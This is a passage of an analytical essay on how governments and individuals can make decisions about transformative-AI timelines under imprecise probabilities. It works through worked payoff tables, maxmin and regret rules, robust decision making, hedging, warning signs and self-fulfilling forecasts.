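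The AI Futures Project's medians moved the other way three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. That is weak support for Mowshowitz's complaint that many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure to update. He gives better evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he points out that six weeks before METR's estimate, an Anthropic document had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

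Augenblick and Rabin's test wouldn't catch this mistake, because it can't distinguish a forecaster who overlooks a piece of evidence from a coherent one who never received it. Someone with badly mistaken beliefs can also revise them consistently. To find such errors, critics have to argue about the evidence or wait for outcomes and score the forecasts against them. Forecasters could make both tasks easier by giving probabilities for the same few events in every update, under the same definitions and conditions. The AI Futures Project's November update focused on superhuman researchers instead of automated coders, so readers can't add it to the table as a fourth row.

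## Which form of forecast a decision needs

Accuracy scores may eventually show which forecasters to trust, but governments and grant-makers have to commit money before then. How precise a forecast they need depends on the plans they are choosing between.

Suppose a minister can fund one of three plans for keeping AI safe. A crash programme immediately hires everyone available and does the most good if transformative AI arrives within five years. A slow build trains people and founds institutions, and does the most good if transformative AI arrives later. A mixed plan does some of each. The minister scores the results, and higher scores are better.

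| Plan | AI within five years | AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 100 | 20 |
| Slow build | 10 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 60 | 60 |

If *p* is the probability that AI arrives within five years, the crash programme has an expected value of 20 + 80*p*, the slow build 90 − 80*p*, and the mixed plan 60. The slow build is best when *p* is below 0.375, the mixed plan when it is between 0.375 and 0.5, and the crash programme when it is above 0.5.

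An adviser who says "somewhere between 0.05 and 0.35" has therefore told the minister enough, because the slow build is best at every probability in that range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. An exact forecast of 0.37 is more precise but a less secure basis for the choice, because the best plan would change if the forecast were one percentage point too low.

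Mistakes in the scores can matter as much as mistakes in the forecast. If the mixed plan were worth 70, it would be the best choice for probabilities from 0.25 to 0.625, and if it were worth 50, it would never be the best. The minister might learn more from a month's study of what the mixed plan would achieve than from another forecast.

### When the range crosses a threshold

A second adviser puts the probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The slow build is best at the bottom of this range, the mixed plan in the middle and the crash programme at the top, so the minister needs a rule for choosing. In this table, a plan's regret at a given probability is how far its expected value falls below the best plan's.

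| Plan | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.6 | Worst expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 36 | 68 | 36 | 38 |
| Slow build | 74 | 42 | 42 | 26 |
| Mixed plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 14 |

A cautious minister could compare the plans by their worst expected values and choose the mixed plan. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their most important condition is that someone who finds two options equally good never thinks a coin toss between them is worse than either option, and may prefer it.

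A coin toss between the crash programme and the slow build might be better than either plan alone. The toss has an expected value of 55 whether AI arrives soon or late, while the crash programme could be worth as little as 36 and the slow build as little as 42. Someone with an exact probability would never value the toss above the better of the two plans. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who like a toss between two equally valued options at least as much as either option, and who meet a few more standard conditions, act as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the one that is worst for it.

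Following the worst-case rule can mean giving up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Under Hanna's curves, which have median waits of six to eighteen years, the chance of arrival within five years is between 10% and 43%. The slow build is worth 82 points at 10% and about 56 at 43%. A minister who looked only at worst cases would still choose the mixed plan, giving up as many as 22 points to avoid losing about 4.

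The rule can also favour an option that nobody with an exact probability would choose. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The bet with the best worst case pays 2.35 whatever happens, yet at every exact chance of heads in that range some other bet has a higher expected payoff. The better bet varies with the chance of heads, so a player who can't tell which one it is has a reason to take the sure payment.

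Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret also leads to the mixed plan when the range is 0.2 to 0.6. With Hanna's range of 10% to 43%, it leads to the slow build, whose largest regret is only about 4, against 22 for the mixed plan. That seems more sensible than the worst-case answer, but the regret rule has the odd defect that a rejected proposal can change the choice between the other plans. Suppose an official proposes an emergency programme that would score 170 if AI arrived within five years and −5 if it didn't. On the range from 0.2 to 0.6 its largest regret is 44, so the minister rejects it. But adding it to the list raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 40, while the crash programme's stays at 38, so the minister now has to switch from the mixed plan to the crash programme.

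Toby Ord has a different complaint about regret, which is that people mistakenly choose the plan that would feel least foolish afterwards over the one likely to achieve most. In his Forethought essay he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect on the world, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first. He would regret writing the book if that happened, but the risk still leaves it with 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

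The formal rule is less one-sided than the feeling Ord describes, because it also counts the regret of abandoning a book there was time to write. But it can still go wrong if people apply it to outcomes and ignore their probabilities. Suppose the book is worth 100 if it comes out in time and nothing otherwise, and a quicker project is worth 60 either way. The largest possible regret is 60 for the book and 40 for the quicker project, so the rule favours the quicker project. On Ord's figures, however, the book has the higher expected value, at 80 compared with 60.

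Isaac Levi's rule allows any plan that is best at some probability in the range. For a range of 0.2 to 0.6, it allows all three plans, so it doesn't help the minister choose. Jon Williamson thinks this kind of paralysis shows that something is wrong with using ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people use ranges partly because some options really are impossible to rank. That is a fair defence of ranges as a description of belief, but a minister who is free to fund the crash programme this year and the slow build next year could end up with two half-finished programmes, the same problem as with Elga's two bets. To avoid this, the minister would at least have to treat the first choice as a commitment.

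A cabinet may have no better option than to use ranges. If its members disagree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes, no compromise between their exact figures can respect every preference they all share. Seamus Bradley, who defends ranges, examined several rules for making decisions with them and then considered decisions about climate change. He called his conclusions "largely negative", because decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

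### Starting from the plan

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems in which experts can't agree on probabilities, such as estimating how much water a region will need in fifty years. Planners start with a plan, use computer models to simulate how it would perform in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they revise the plan and test it again.

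Suppose the minister's slow build is training AI inspectors. The planners don't know in which year, from 1 to 20, AI will arrive, whether training will take four, six or eight years, or whether a later government will cut the budget after year 10. Combining these possibilities gives 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 futures.

The plan fails in 66 of the futures. In 36, AI arrives before the inspectors have finished training, and in the other 30 it arrives after the budget has gone. The planners therefore add a small team of experienced engineers who can start work after one year, and they put the money for all twenty years into a fund that later governments can't touch. The revised plan fails in only six futures, and in all six AI arrives in year 1.

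Nobody has had to estimate when AI will arrive, but the analysis still requires judgments of probability at several points. The planners had to decide which futures were plausible enough to test. As with the climate scenarios, the share of futures that end in failure is not the probability of failure, so 66 failures in 120 futures do not mean a 55% chance of failure.

The minister also needs to consider probability when the repairs cost money. If the team of engineers costs the equivalent of 3 points and would save 50 in an early arrival, it is worth having as long as the chance of an early arrival is above 6%. The minister can then ask forecasters whether they are confident that the chance is above 6%, which is much easier than estimating the chance itself. Hanna's whole range is above 6%. If the minister decides not to prepare for AI arriving in year 1, it is presumably because that seems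 too unlikely to justify the expense.

Sarma and colleagues apply a simpler version of this idea to AI policy. They separate investments that are useful whenever AI arrives from policies that make sense only on some timelines. The first group includes technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which suit an early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which suits a later one. The division is helpful but still depends on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if AI arrives as early as some company leaders expect.

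### Hedging and slow work

Hedging means giving up some value in the most likely case to do better in others. A forecaster with an exact probability has a reason to hedge only if spending has diminishing returns. If half the money bought half the results, a minister who split the budget between the crash programme and the slow build would score 55 whenever AI arrived. But at any exact probability, at least one of the two plans is worth 55 or more by itself, so splitting the money would never beat funding the better plan alone. The mixed plan scores 60 because the first money spent on each kind of work usually does the most good. Someone who follows the worst-case rule has a reason to hedge even without diminishing returns.

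Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. This doesn't require exaggerating the probability. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance, and work aimed at it would do twice as much good if it happens as other work would do if it doesn't. Weighting each case by its probability and the good that work would do gives early arrival 40% of the total weight. He thinks governments hedge too little, but people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival.

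He is concerned that they neglect work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or rising through a government department. Suppose a slow project would achieve *k* times as much as a quick one if it finished before AI arrived, and nothing otherwise. The slow project has the higher expected value as long as the chance of AI arriving first is below 1 − 1/*k*. That threshold is 50% if the slow project would achieve twice as much, and 90% if it would achieve ten times as much. People who disagree widely about timelines can therefore agree to choose a slow project if it would achieve enough.

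Ord's example of how work can compound is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He and William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. The essay would not have used an organisation that never grew as its example, so anybody estimating *k* for a new project needs to count those organisations too. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

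Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are working on it now than will be later, and that plans for the near future can be more concrete. He also expected most of this work to remain useful if AI came later. Ord accepted these points but didn't think they applied to everyone. A safety researcher can redirect a project within weeks, while somebody ten years into a civil service career may have no quick project worth switching to.

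Individuals therefore don't each have to prepare for every date. Ord would rather see people specialise according to their opportunities, with funders checking that someone is preparing for each plausible period. A government has to cover more of the possibilities itself. Ord compares it to the mayor of a town beside a volcano, who needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there are ten years to build them.

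Plans for a later arrival of transformative AI also need to suit a different world. By 2035 the United States will have held at least two more presidential elections, and other companies may be in the lead. Ord therefore advises people with long-term plans not to tailor them too closely to today's politics, and not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

### Unequal costs and warning signs

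People often argue for preparing early because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. This affects how likely early arrival must be for a minister choosing only between the crash programme and the slow build to prefer the crash programme. The crash programme loses 70 points if AI arrives late, and the slow build loses 90 if it arrives early. The crash programme is therefore better when the probability of early arrival is above 70/(70 + 90), or about 44%. If being unprepared meant losing 700 points instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 9%, and a very rough forecast would be enough.

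Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. The costs of acting too soon are real but harder to see. Regulation may favour large companies over start-ups, restrict tools that people could use for defence, and discourage research without anyone noticing its absence. If these hidden costs raised the cost of acting too soon from 70 to 140, the threshold would go from 9% back up to 17%. A minister who says that the costs are unequal should therefore estimate both.

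The minister could also begin with the slow build and switch to the crash programme if warning signs appeared. Suppose a late switch would score 70 if AI arrived within five years. If the signs always appeared in time and never gave a false alarm, this plan's expected score would be 90 − 20*p*, which is better than any of the original three plans at every probability below 0.7. Both advisers could then recommend it without settling their disagreement. If the signs appeared in time in only half of the cases where AI arrived early, the crash programme would be better at probabilities above about 0.54, and the second adviser's range would again fall on both sides of a threshold.

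The signs that Sarma and colleagues propose include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a late arrival, but Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and then argue about what it means once AI has crossed it.

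That caution has a drawback, because a government that only promises to reassess can keep reassessing without ever deciding. A reasonable compromise would be to commit in advance to a meeting, a named official and a deadline for a decision, but not to a particular decision.

The sign that should trigger a policy also depends on the policy. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests before release. They would base help for displaced workers on what happens to jobs and wages. But a government can't create a retraining system or better unemployment insurance in a month, so it needs to build these before the signs appear. Sarma and colleagues would support research and training steadily, whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.

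### Whether better timelines would change anyone's plans

In a 2025 debate on an online forum, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, argued that timelines receive far more attention than they deserve. She said people had known for at least two years that the danger was too great and too close, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, as though their work would have no value if AI arrived later.

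A commenter agreed that people rely too much on medians but listed decisions that a narrower forecast would improve. Campaigners could better judge whether the current American administration will make the most important choices about AI, students whether they have time for graduate school, and donors whether to spend now or save. Technical researchers would have a better idea of whether the AI that matters most will resemble today's. The commenter added that most people with power over AI don't yet believe that transformative AI is coming soon, and that careful forecasts had helped get governments' attention. The campaigner replied that timelines frighten newcomers and lead people to quibble about dates.

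The minister's table suggests when each of them is right. At a probability of 0.3, the slow build has an expected result of 66. A study that will move the estimate to either 0.25 or 0.35 has no value for this decision, because the slow build is best in both cases. A study that is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.5 raises the expected result to 71, because the minister would drop the slow build at 0.5. Perfect foresight would raise it to 93. A better forecast is worth paying for only if it might move someone's estimate across a threshold and costs less than the expected improvement.

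A forecast is unlikely to change the decision of a campaigner who thinks a pause is the best policy at any plausible date. Her advice to choose a plan that works on any timeline is harder to apply to everyone else. The mixed plan is worth 60 at every probability, but someone with good reason to put the probability at 0.1 would lose 22 points by choosing it over the slow build. The donors and students in the commenter's list don't have a plan that is best on all timelines, and some of them are probably close to a threshold at which their best plan changes.

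Sarma and colleagues also value better forecasting because even a government that relies on adapting as it goes has to know which indicators to watch, and whether a jump in a test score reflects a real gain in ability. This favours research on measurement and nearer milestones over further attempts to refine estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

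The minister's table assumes that the choice of plan has no effect on when AI arrives. Troffaes states this assumption, which is harmless for bets on a coin but may be false for AI policy. At a probability of 0.45, the mixed plan is best and the slow build is worth only 54. But if the slow build includes an international agreement that lowers the probability to 0.3, it is worth 66 and becomes the best choice. The minister therefore needs a separate forecast for each plan. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasters to say how their timelines would change under different investment levels or diplomatic policies.

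Publishing a forecast can also affect the outcome. Moore's law, the best-known example in computing, began in the 1960s as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry later based its plans on it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon might similarly speed up its arrival by attracting money and talented people. They might also alarm governments into slowing AI down, which would make the forecasts less likely to come true.

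A self-fulfilling forecast can look accurate partly because publishing it changed the probability of the event. Suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives by some date is 20% plus half the published probability, because investors respond to the forecast. If forecasters publish 40%, the chance becomes 40% and the forecast is exactly right, but 20 of those 40 percentage points come from publishing it.

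Sometimes no single probability can be right, because publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a government will restrict AI if the published probability of transformative AI is 50% or more, and that the chance of its arrival is 20% with restrictions and 60% without them. A forecaster who publishes 60% triggers the restrictions and is 40 points too high, while one who publishes 20% does not trigger them and is 40 points too low. Every other number is wrong too, because any figure below 50% leads to a 60% chance and any figure of 50% or more leads to a 20% chance.

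The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both probabilities, 60% without restrictions and 20% with them. Both remain correct whatever the government does, and the gap between them shows how much the restrictions would lower the probability. As with any conditional forecast, though, nobody can score the forecast whose condition is never met.
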